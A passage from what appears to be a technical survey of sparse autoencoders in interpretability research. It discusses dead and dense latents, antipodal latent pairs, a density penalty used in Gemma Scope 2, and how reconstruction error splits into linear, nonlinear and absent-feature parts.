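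On the attention output of layer 15, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, ordinary TopK training left an average of 16,144 latents (49%) dead. AuxK reduced that to 55. Active Subspace Initialization reduced it to 4 and had a slightly lower reconstruction error than AuxK. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size gave worse results than no projection, so the choice of directions matters as well as their number.

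With about a million latents, Wang and colleagues report that the share of dead latents fell from 87% to under 1% when they combined the new initialization with a different optimizer, SparseAdam. At that size, the initialization alone left many latents dead, more than AuxK did. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients. If a latent stays inactive for a long time, its averages become outdated, and when it finally fires they can cause an oversized update that makes it inactive again. SparseAdam updates a latent's averages only when the latent has a gradient.

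In the large dictionaries, Active Subspace Initialization without SparseAdam left more latents dead than AuxK but still reconstructed the activations better. Wang and colleagues infer that the latents AuxK revived contributed little to the reconstruction.

### Trouble at 2% or at 60%

Simon and colleagues find that low rank causes latents to die mainly when the rank is below 2% of the dimensions, while Wang and colleagues find a severe problem at 60%. The two groups measured these percentages in very different ways.

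| | Simon and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mostly residual streams, from 19 networks | Attention outputs of language models |
| Latents | 8,192 | 16,384 to about a million |
| Active per token | 64 | 32 to 128 |
| When they count dead latents | At initialization | After training on 800 million tokens |
| Starting value of the bias | The center of the activations | Zero |
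| Effective rank computed from | Variances | Singular values (proportional to standard deviations) |

The last row alone could explain much of the gap. For example, if 10 of 1,000 principal directions have a variance of 100 and the other 990 have a variance of 1, the effective rank is 197 (20% of the dimensions) when computed from the variances, but 882 (88%) when computed from the standard deviations, which are 10 and 1. Taking square roots makes the weak directions count for more, so Wang and colleagues' 60% would be lower if computed from the variances, by an amount that depends on the full list of variances.

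A larger dictionary and greater sparsity widen the gap further. To stay alive, a latent has to rank in the top 0.8% on some token when 64 of 8,192 latents are active, but in the top 0.15% when 50 of 32,768 are. An imbalance between directions that does no harm in the smaller dictionary can therefore kill latents in the larger one.

But the starting bias may matter most. The 2% threshold applies to centered activations, whereas Wang and colleagues started both biases at zero, as He and colleagues did in Llama Scope. Some latents trained on attention outputs could therefore have died because of an offset in the activations, not because of low rank. In Simon and colleagues' data, 67.5% of the latents for a ModernBERT layer with an effective rank of 38% were dead before centering, and none were dead after.

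The success of Active Subspace Initialization doesn't settle this, because the method may also remove an offset. It computes its directions from centered data. If the mean lies mostly outside the 768 directions it keeps, projecting the encoder rows onto them makes $u_i \cdot \mu$ nearly zero, just as centering would. The random-subspace control doesn't distinguish the two explanations, since a random projection shrinks the shift and the signal by about the same factor.

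One result suggests that any offset is moderate. AuxK left only 55 latents dead on the layer 15 attention output, although according to Simon and colleagues it can't revive latents whose pre-activations are always negative. Most of the latents that were dead there without AuxK had therefore probably lost the TopK competition, which could result from either cause. Training the same SAEs on centered attention outputs, with and without the new initialization, would show how much each cause contributes.

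The remedies also work in different settings. Active Subspace Initialization made little difference on residual streams, which are already close to full rank. It failed when training started with many active latents and gradually reduced the number, as the Llama Scope recipe does, because the latents' directions drifted out of the chosen subspace. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that it prevented dead latents only if the subspace had just one or two directions, which forces thousands of latents to start on a line or a plane. Whitening was the only method that worked there without this restriction.

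### What a high dead fraction can diagnose

A high dead fraction can thus indicate an offset or a low effective rank. It doesn't measure how many concepts the network has, because both properties can change while the number of features stays the same. Simon and colleagues' artificial data always contained 100 features, with five active at a time. When they changed only a constant added to one dimension, the share of latents still dead after long training rose from almost none to 75–90%.

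A low effective rank doesn't imply few features either. Suppose a layer has 101 independent features with perpendicular directions, each active on 1% of tokens. One has a strength of 100 and the others have a strength of 1. Variance grows with the square of strength, so the strong feature accounts for 99% of the variance and the effective rank is only about 1.1.

A lower share of dead latents can come with fewer recovered concepts. On ESM3, rescaling each token's activations without centering them reduced the dead share from about 75% to about 20%, but the resulting SAE recovered fewer biological concepts than the one with 75% dead.

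A researcher can check for geometric causes of the 5,530 dead latents in the invented log with little compute. The test is to initialize a new SAE of the same shape, run it untrained on a batch of activations, and count the dead latents before and after subtracting the geometric median. If many are dead before and few after, the layer has an offset. If many are dead even after centering, the researcher can next check the variance along each principal direction. If few are dead in either case, the latents in the log probably died during training. This happened in a centered ReLU SAE that Simon and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where no latents were dead at the start and a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of them.

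## What dense latents represent

Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, don't fit the assumption that each feature is absent from most tokens. The invented log has only 37 of them, but they account for about 15% of the dictionary's activity.

Some researchers have treated dense latents as noise that a better training loss should remove. Others think that a network represents certain variables on every token, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, and that a dictionary can capture these only with latents that fire often.

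Researchers suspect that dense latents are noise mainly because of their interpretability scores. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the dense latents in their JumpReLU SAEs tended to be less interpretable than the rest. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, compared two SAEs trained with different seeds and found that latents with low auto-interpretability scores fired more often, whether or not they had a close match in the other SAE. But a low score is weak evidence of noise, because latents with easily described triggers score higher on the test, as the experiments with random networks showed. A latent that tracks position in a sentence might score low because it would fire on text about any topic.

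The number of dense latents also depends on the method. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. (A Gated SAE uses separate calculations to decide whether a latent is active and how strongly.) At similar reconstruction quality, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents above 10% density than Gated SAEs, though never more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 80 latents. At a threshold of 1%, however, Gated SAEs had about as many latents above it as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among the dictionaries that reconstructed best.

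The difference at 10% may come from how each method limits or penalizes activity. TopK and the L0 penalty count every active latent equally, however strong it is, so a direction with large variation on every token is a good use of an active latent. The L1 penalty used for Gated SAEs also grows with the strength of the activation, so a strong latent that is nearly always on adds a large penalty.

### Two latents for one direction

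*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. It mainly covers Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Many of the dense latents form antipodal pairs, which are two latents that point in almost exactly opposite directions.

Such pairs arise because an ordinary SAE's activations can't be negative. Suppose the network represents a signed variable $a$ along a direction $v$. One latent can only cover the positive values, so the dictionary needs a second one for the negative values:

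$$a\,v = \text{ReLU}(a)\,v + \text{ReLU}(-a)\,(-v).$$

The activations of the two latents are 3 and 0 when $a = 3$, and 0 and 2 when $a = -2$. *AbsTopK* (2025) calls this split a direct consequence of the non-negativity constraint.

Even if the variable is present on every token, neither latent fires on all of them. If $a$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each latent in a ReLU SAE fires on half of the tokens. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1, each fires on 16%. With a somewhat higher threshold, each would fire on less than 10% and no longer count as dense, even though the network would be the same.

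To measure pairing, Sun and colleagues compare each latent's encoder row $u_i$ and decoder column $v_i$ with those of every other latent. The antipodality score is the largest product of the two cosine similarities:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(u_i, u_j)\,\cos(v_i, v_j).$$

Two latents with cosines of −0.95 and −0.98 would score 0.93. A pair of near-duplicates would also score highly, because two positive cosines have a positive product. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found scores near 1 only where both cosines were close to −1.

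Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The trend also held for TopK SAEs and for GPT-2. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that the two members of a pair never fire on the same token, as the equation implies.

The 37 dense latents in the invented log might therefore represent only about 19 directions. An SAE with signed activations could represent each direction with one latent, and researchers have built several such SAEs. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained one design at three sites in each of two language models. Depending on the site and the dictionary size, between 4% and 77% of the latents had both positive and negative activations often enough to count as two-sided.

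In a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues found that the two sides of a signed latent rarely had meanings that anyone could name as opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment. The audit covered latents in general, not only dense ones, but it suggests that an antipodal pair is evidence of a signed direction, and that a separate test is needed to determine what the pair means.

Allowing signed activations doesn't always improve reconstruction. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), switching from TopK to AbsTopK, which keeps the largest activations of either sign, reduced the error by 30–40% in some synthetic tests. Contrary to earlier results, it increased the error on activations from a language model and a vision model.

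### Removing the dense subspace

Non-negativity explains why there are two latents per direction, but not why the directions are active so often. To find out whether training causes the density, Sun and colleagues removed the relevant part of the activations and trained again:

1. Train a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, using a billion tokens.
2. Find the subspace that its dense latents span, and a set of perpendicular unit vectors $Q$ for it.
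3. Remove that subspace from every activation vector: $x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$.
4. Train a new SAE on the vectors $x'$ and measure the activation densities.
5. As a control, repeat steps 2–4 with an equal number of non-dense latents.

The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control, with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Sun and colleagues report "virtually no dense latents". They also found that the number of dense latents stabilized within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training would probably not have removed them.

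Few new dense latents formed in the remaining directions, as they should have if the training recipe made some latents dense whatever the data. The density therefore depends on something in the removed part of the activations, which is good evidence that dense latents are not only a by-product of training. The comparison with Gated SAEs shows that the recipe still affects how many latents cover the removed directions and how often each one fires.

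It is less clear what the removed part contained. It may simply have accounted for a lot of variance. The control matched the number of latents but not their variance, and latents that fire constantly probably account for more. A stricter control would remove an equal share of variance from other directions. An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025), reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. Sun and colleagues found this only partly true. One antipodal pair typically reconstructed most of the first principal direction, but the other dense latents did not lie mainly in the top five principal directions. High variance along the few strongest directions is therefore not the whole explanation.

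Part of the removed subspace may also have been a constant offset. A latent that helps reconstruct such an offset can be active on nearly every token without tracking anything that varies between tokens. In the workshop paper on high-frequency latents, these latents were unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector, and Sun and colleagues found the same in a group of dense latents.

A third possibility is that many sparse features share a direction. Suppose 200 features each occur independently on 1% of tokens, and all their directions have a small component along the same vector $v$. At least one of them is active on

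$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

of tokens. A latent along $v$ could then be dense although every feature is sparse. Removing $v$ would eliminate the dense latent, just as in the experiment. Sun and colleagues themselves suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and they call telling the two apart an open challenge.

The experiment also does not show that the network uses these directions, because it did not measure what later computation does with the removed subspace. Showing that it does requires evidence about particular latents.

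### Six classes of dense latents

Sun and colleagues used automatic tests to sort the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes. The cutoffs are reasonable for illustration but don't mark sharp boundaries, and a few latents passed more than one test.

| Class | Where it appears | Test | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10; position in the whole text throughout | Rank correlation with distance from a boundary above 0.4 in size | Correlation |
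| Meaningful words | Mainly early layers | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 | Correlation |
| Principal component | Across layers | Cosine above 0.75 with the first principal direction | Geometry |
| Alphabet | Last layer | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character | Output weights |
| Nullspace | Mainly the last layers | More than 0.2 of the encoder row lies in ten directions that barely affect token scores | Geometry, plus ablation for some |
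| Context-binding | Middle layers | More than 75% of changes in the text go in the steered direction | Steering |

**Position.** Sun and colleagues projected activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto each dense latent's decoder direction, then correlated the result with the distance from the last period, the last line break and the start of the text. Some latents had clearly stronger correlations than the rest. One of these did not respond when the researchers inserted extra line breaks for formatting, which suggests that it tracks paragraphs rather than the line-break character.

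A position signal is a natural candidate for a dense feature, because every token has a position and position helps predict, for example, when a sentence will end. But this evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not change these latents to see whether the model's predictions of periods or paragraph breaks changed. Distances from periods and from line breaks are also correlated in ordinary text, so it is hard to tell sentence latents from paragraph latents.

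**Meaningful words.** Sun and colleagues tested whether parts of speech predict when dense latents fire, using about 200,000 labeled tokens. Single categories such as verbs predicted firing poorly. A broader group of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. "Meaningful word" is a rough label for these latents, because the researchers chose the broad group after narrower ones had failed, and an AUC of 0.8 leaves much of the firing unexplained.

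**Principal component.** The pair that reconstructs most of the first principal direction was not easy to interpret and fit none of the other classes. It also appeared in SAEs with other sizes and L0 values. This class describes where the latents are in activation space but not what they represent.

**Alphabet.** A latent in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, because only a normalization step and the unembedding matrix follow it. The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so multiplying a latent's decoder column by this matrix shows which tokens the latent promotes and suppresses. At layer 25, 114 latents passed the alphabet test. Of these, 21 were dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense latents. One of the 21 fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R.

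These latents concern the first letter of the next token, not the current one. The evidence comes from the weights that produce the output, so it is stronger than a correlation with the text. It shows how activity along the direction changes the token scores, but not how much the model's predictions depend on that activity in practice.

**Nullspace.** Some directions of the final vector barely affect the token scores but account for much of the vector's length. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had more than 0.2 of their encoder row in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Three quarters of those latents were dense, and the group contained 40% of the SAE's dense latents.

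A direction that the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing can still affect the output through RMSNorm. A large value along it shrinks everything else, as with the large dimensions that Qiu and colleagues studied. The token scores then move closer together, and the model's prediction becomes less certain.

Sun and colleagues tested this by fixing the activation's component along a latent's direction at a constant value and measuring the entropy of the next-token prediction, which is higher when the model is less certain. Doing this for some nullspace latents changed the entropy far more than doing it for 50 randomly chosen latents. For one pair of nullspace latents, the intervention lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when the researchers also held the RMSNorm divisor at its original value, as expected if the pair affects entropy through the normalization. The pair's combined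 activation also correlated strongly with the entropy.

This is the most convincing case of a dense direction that the network uses, because the researchers changed the direction, measured a specific effect and then blocked the proposed route for that effect. The finding applies to only some nullspace latents. Others had a negligible effect on entropy, so lying in the nullspace is not enough to establish a latent's function.

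Some antipodal pairs in the middle layers are **context-binding** latents. They fire on long, unbroken stretches of text, and their apparent meaning changes from one text to the next. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from passages about the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works like a register, marking which idea in the current text is active.

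They tested this by having Gemma continue a text first without intervention, and then with its activations steered toward one latent of the pair or the other, at twice the latent's earlier strength in that text. Another language model judged which latent's earlier passages each continuation resembled more. The main measure was the share of changes in judgment that went in the intended direction, which was 76.5% for one layer 12 pair and 81.5% for one layer 13 pair. If steering had no effect on the topic, this share should be about 50%.

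For the 11 best pairs, the judge found 2–5% of the comparisons unclear when it used passages from the same text, and 53–80% when it used passages from other texts. The same direction thus pushes the model toward different ideas in different texts, so later layers must combine it with other information from the context to determine the idea.

This fits the register hypothesis, but Sun and colleagues don't regard it as proof of a binding mechanism. The direction might instead represent one abstract property that is hard to put into words, such as the difference between background and new information. Passages from the same text also share vocabulary and subject matter, which makes any comparison easier to judge. Because the researchers steered with activations at twice their natural strength, the experiment shows that the direction can influence the topic, but not whether it normally does.

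Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents. Coverage is relatively high in the last layer, where the nullspace and alphabet classes together could include up to 60% of the dense latents, though some of those have no known function. Coverage must be lower in other layers. The classes also come from one model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer. The title *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* is therefore more general than the evidence. It holds well for the entropy pair and is plausible for the position latents, but most dense latents could still be features or bugs.

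### The subspace recurs, the latents do not

The workshop paper on high-frequency latents reports that the individual latents differ between SAEs trained with different random seeds, but span roughly the same subspace.

Sparsity normally helps to fix the individual directions, but it can't do this for variables that are always active. Take two signed variables $a$ and $b$ along perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$. The same vector can also be written with directions halfway between them:

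$$a\,v_1 + b\,v_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{v_1+v_2}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{v_1-v_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If only one of the variables is nonzero on most tokens, the left side usually needs one active latent and the right side needs two, so a sparsity penalty favors the original directions. If both are nonzero on every token, each version needs two active latents, so the penalty favors neither, and the random starting values can determine which version training produces. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that dense latents may span the network's true dense directions without lining up with them.

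Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar result in a synthetic experiment. They placed 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them confined to a single plane, and trained TopK SAEs with different seeds. The other 80 features recurred in nearly every run, while those in the plane had a match in another run only about a quarter of the time. The comparison with dense latents is only an analogy, because the instability came from crowding in the plane rather than constant activity, and the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in real models mostly fired rarely.

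For dense latents, comparing subspaces is therefore safer than matching latents one by one. Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align, with 0° for directions they share and 90° for perpendicular ones. Sun and colleagues computed the median angle between the dense subspaces of each pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B, using latents that fired on more than 20% of tokens. The dense subspaces were similar within layers 0–4 and within layers 10–22, while those of the last few layers differed sharply from the rest. Subspaces spanned by 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents were close to perpendicular between layers.

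Because the dense subspace persists across many layers, it is unlikely that each SAE produced its own arbitrarily. But an offset or another geometric property of the activations could persist and recur in the same way. Repeating the removal experiment on a randomly initialized Gemma would show how much of the density exists before training, but Sun and colleagues did not do this.

A label such as "sentence position" for a single dense latent needs particular care, because another run could spread the same information over two pairs of latents that also carry something else. To support a claim about position, a researcher can instead test whether the whole dense subspace predicts position, and whether removing the predictive direction from the activations changes the model's behavior.

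### A penalty on density

Researchers at Google DeepMind took a different approach and changed the loss so that dense latents would not form. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the method in 2025. Since L0 is the sum of the activation densities $p_i$, one latent that fires on half of the tokens costs the same as 50 latents that each fire on 1%. The L0 penalty therefore controls the average density but not the spread, and TopK has the same limitation. Their alternative adds a quadratic term:

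$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right).$$

The constant $p_0$ sets the density at which the extra term becomes important. Ordinary latents have densities well below $p_0$, so the term barely changes their penalty. The table shows the sum inside the penalty for three ways of producing the same amount of activity, with $p_0 = 0.1$ as an example.

| Latents | Density of each | L0 penalty | Quadratic penalty |
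|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Smith and colleagues used the penalty to train SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It largely eliminated the dense latents without noticeably changing the rest of the density histogram. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU loss at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had expected somewhat worse reconstruction in the JumpReLU paper, where they suggested that Gated SAEs might already reconstruct about as well as an SAE without dense latents can.

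To judge whether the remaining latents were better, Smith and colleagues also changed the interpretability score. The usual average counts every latent equally, so a few dense latents have almost no influence on it. Their alternative weights each latent's score $s_i$ by its density:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Suppose the 37 dense latents in the invented log each score 0.3 for interpretability and the other 31,297 living latents each score 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.80, because the dense latents are too few to affect it noticeably. The average weighted by activity is 0.72, because the dense latents account for 15% of the activity. The weighted average is more practical because it estimates how interpretable a latent is likely to be if someone picks one that is active on a random token.

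The new penalty showed no clear advantage on the ordinary average. On the weighted average, SAEs with the new penalty tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs did best at low L0. The weighted average fell as L0 increased for nearly all the SAEs, but with the new penalty it began to rise again at high L0. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this rise. Within each SAE, latents that fired more often generally had lower scores, but the SAEs with the new penalty still had some latents that were both frequent and interpretable.

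Google DeepMind later used the idea in Gemma Scope 2, its public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a main penalty that holds L0 near a target and a second that acts on high-frequency latents. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the frequency penalty prevented such latents from forming. Their absence is therefore a result of the loss, so comparing these dictionaries with the original Gemma Scope can't show that Gemma 3 has fewer dense signals than Gemma 2.

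### Does splitting a dense latent help?

In a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, which presents the penalty, a reader raises the main objection. Dense latents might be the basis directions of a dense subspace or of a common multidimensional feature, in which case they would fire often and look uninterpretable at first. Forcing the dictionary to split them into rarer latents could raise the interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's features. The commenter also objects that the new term has no rationale beyond its effect on the histogram, whereas a standard sparsity loss is justified by its relation to how briefly one can describe the activations.

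Smith and colleagues had listed much the same doubts. They were unsure whether dense latents should be removed at all. They also noted that the penalty might just split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret, and that Gated SAEs might be doing this too. Replying to the comment, one of them called it "pretty plausible" that something pathological was happening, but defended the method on the practical grounds that machine learning has often made progress with improvised training methods, provided that the evaluation measures what matters. The commenter accepted the principle but doubted that auto-interpretability scores measure what matters.

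The disagreement is about what a given dense latent represented before the penalty split it. Suppose it tracked position in the sentence as a single number. The penalty might replace it with separate latents for the beginning, middle and end, each of which activates less often and is easier to describe. Scores would rise, but the dictionary would no longer show that the network uses one variable. If the latent was instead a mixture of 200 sparse features that share a direction, splitting it could recover some of those features. Scores would rise in that case too, so a higher score can't show which kind of latent was split.

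Sun and colleagues found good evidence that some dense latents represent real signals, but no explanation for most dense latents. Some therefore probably represent real signals and others probably don't, and a uniform penalty on density treats them alike. That may be acceptable for someone who wants readable descriptions of text, but it risks hiding the signals that are active on every token from someone who wants to know how the network computes.

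The entropy pair can be used to test the penalty, because the pair's effect on the output is known. A researcher could train dictionaries with and without the penalty on the same layer, then find the latents that represent the pair's direction when the penalty is applied. If equal changes along each of these latents still shift the entropy by about the same amount through RMSNorm, and do little else, the penalty has split one variable across several latents. If the new latents have clearly different effects on the output, the original pair had probably combined several variables, and the split has made the dictionary match the network more closely.

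## What unexplained variance leaves out

The invented log has an FVU of 0.18. The unexplained part could be rare features that a bigger dictionary would learn, dense activity that 60 latents can't express, or mistakes with features the SAE has already learned. It's worth checking which baseline the 0.18 uses before trying to tell these causes apart.

### Different baselines for the same error

The average squared length of an activation vector has two parts, one from the mean and one from the variation around it:

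$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2 = (1+\gamma^2)\,\|\sigma\|^2.$$

FVU divides the error by the variance, $\|\sigma\|^2$. Dividing by the full squared length instead makes the result smaller by a factor of $1+\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the outlier severity. Simon and colleagues measured a $\gamma$ of about 15 in layers of two protein networks, and at 15 the factor is 226. An error equal to 20% of the variance then gives an FVU of 0.20 but only about 0.0009 when divided by the full squared length. By the second measure, an SAE that returned the mean activation for every token would appear to explain 99.6% of the activations.

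Smaller differences in the formula matter too. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) divide the variance of the error by the variance of the activations. Their formula gives zero if a reconstruction is off by the same vector on every token, while the FVU defined earlier counts that error in full. Gao and colleagues scale every activation vector to length one before they encode it and compute the error, so a token with huge activations counts no more than any other.

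### When one direction holds most of the variance

Subtracting the mean doesn't solve the whole problem, because the remaining variance can be spread very unevenly across directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along the first principal direction. The paper attributes this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of the text.

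If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance, the FVU is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the first direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported FVU. This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the models measured. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the first direction, so $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ was about 890 times the reported FVU.

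How much this affects published dictionaries depends on preprocessing. The table gives the median ratio of $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ to the total FVU.

| Public dictionaries | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries | 1.02–1.05 |

The Qwen Scope figure comes from the roughly 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations. When Delisle and Tan dropped them, the ratio fell to about 1.03. For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. Dropping only the first token of each text isn't always enough. It reduced the first direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

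A TopK SAE can also reconstruct the dominant direction $v$ in many equally good ways. It could use one latent along $v$, or two latents that each point partly along a perpendicular direction $u$:

$$a\,v = \frac{a}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{a}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both versions have zero error. But removing one of the two latents leaves an uncancelled piece of $u$, which can do a lot of damage. Such latents therefore look very important in ablation tests. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty, which favors the single latent because its total activation is lower, raised the share with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. The reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%, so the FVU did not reveal the difference.

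Delisle and Tan propose removing the first direction before training and adding it back afterwards. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error in the remaining directions by 34%. Without this step, the SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on the dominant direction whenever a token had massive activations.

### The constant in the scaling law

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls with the number of latents $n$ roughly as

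$$L(n) = A\,n^{-\beta} + e.$$

The constant $e$ is the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. It had seemed unnecessary, because an arbitrarily large dictionary can reconstruct anything, but including it made the curve fit much better.

In their formula for GPT-4, the constant depends on the number of active latents, $k$, and equals about $0.27\,k^{-0.085}$. With $k = 64$ it is about 0.19, or roughly 70% of the total error of about 0.26 that the formula gives for 16 million latents.

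The researchers guess that activations contain components with different amounts of structure. A few latents can describe a vector well only if it is made of a few recurring pieces, which random noise is not. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian data, the error fell with dictionary size with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 activations of a similar dimension. Doubling the dictionary reduces the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on the activations. For a mixture of structure and noise, the error would fall quickly at first and then more slowly, and adding a constant to the fitted curve is a convenient way to account for the slowdown.

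On this account, the "constant" would still be falling, but too slowly to notice. The experiment shows that noise could cause the bend, but not that GPT-4's activations contain noise. Variables active on every token or some limitation of the training method could have a similar effect. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a fitted limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone has measured, not a proven minimum for every method.

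### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error $e = x - \hat{x}$. If the error were patternless noise, $x$ would not help predict it. They tested whether it does on 329 public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activation vectors. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct. This also excludes any massive activations on the first token.

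They ran three regressions:

1. Predict the squared length of the error from the activation: $\|e\|^2 \approx a \cdot x$.
2. Predict the whole error vector from the activation: $e \approx Bx$.
3. Predict a larger SAE's squared error on each token from a smaller SAE's: $\|e_{\text{large}}\|^2 \approx c\,\|e_{\text{small}}\|^2$.

They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the prediction captures on new data.

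The first regression reached an $R^2$ of 70–95%, but in the layer-by-layer comparison its $R^2$ was lower in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation vector or the number of active latents, did much worse than the full activation.

Missing features would make the error's length predictable, as a simple case shows. Suppose the SAE lacks some features whose directions $y_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature $i$ is either off or has a fixed strength $s_i$. Each active missing feature then adds $s_i^2$ to the squared error. If $a = \sum_i s_i\,y_i$, it also adds $s_i^2$ to the product $a \cdot x$, so $a \cdot x$ predicts the squared error exactly when the remaining features are perpendicular to the missing ones. Real features vary in strength and overlap, so the prediction is only approximate.

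The second regression had an $R^2$ of 15–72%, with lower values for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain this result. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, and a linear map could simply lengthen them, but then the predicted error would point the same way as $x$, and its cosine with $x$ was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues say that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. This is a loose summary, because they averaged $R^2$ over dimensions and gave a dimension with little error the same weight as one with a lot.

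The third regression also worked well, even though it has only one adjustable parameter. Larger SAEs mostly reconstruct poorly the same tokens that smaller ones do.

### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

The second regression splits the error into a linear part $Bx$ and whatever remains. Measured against the variance of the activations, the remainder is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx).$$

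In middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part of the unexplained variance stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at the same L0, while the linear part shrank. In the other layers examined, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat with width, though few SAEs were available there. Increasing the number of active latents reduced the nonlinear part.

To get a third component, Engels and colleagues fitted a power law with a constant to the total FVU. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the curve as

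$$\text{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

With 16,384 latents, this comes to about 0.31. The linear and nonlinear errors of the SAE with that size and an L0 of about 60 were roughly equal, which allows a rough breakdown:

| Component | Approximate FVU | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear error | 0.16 | What remains after the linear prediction | Measured |
| Linear error | 0.03 | The fitted limit minus the nonlinear error | Extrapolated |
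| Absent features | 0.12 | The current FVU minus the fitted limit | Extrapolated and interpreted |

The first row needs only a regression. The other two assume that the curve continues beyond the largest SAE and that the nonlinear error stays flat. The name "absent features" needs something more, a model of what activations are made of:

$$x = \sum_i w_i\,y_i + \text{Dense}(x).$$

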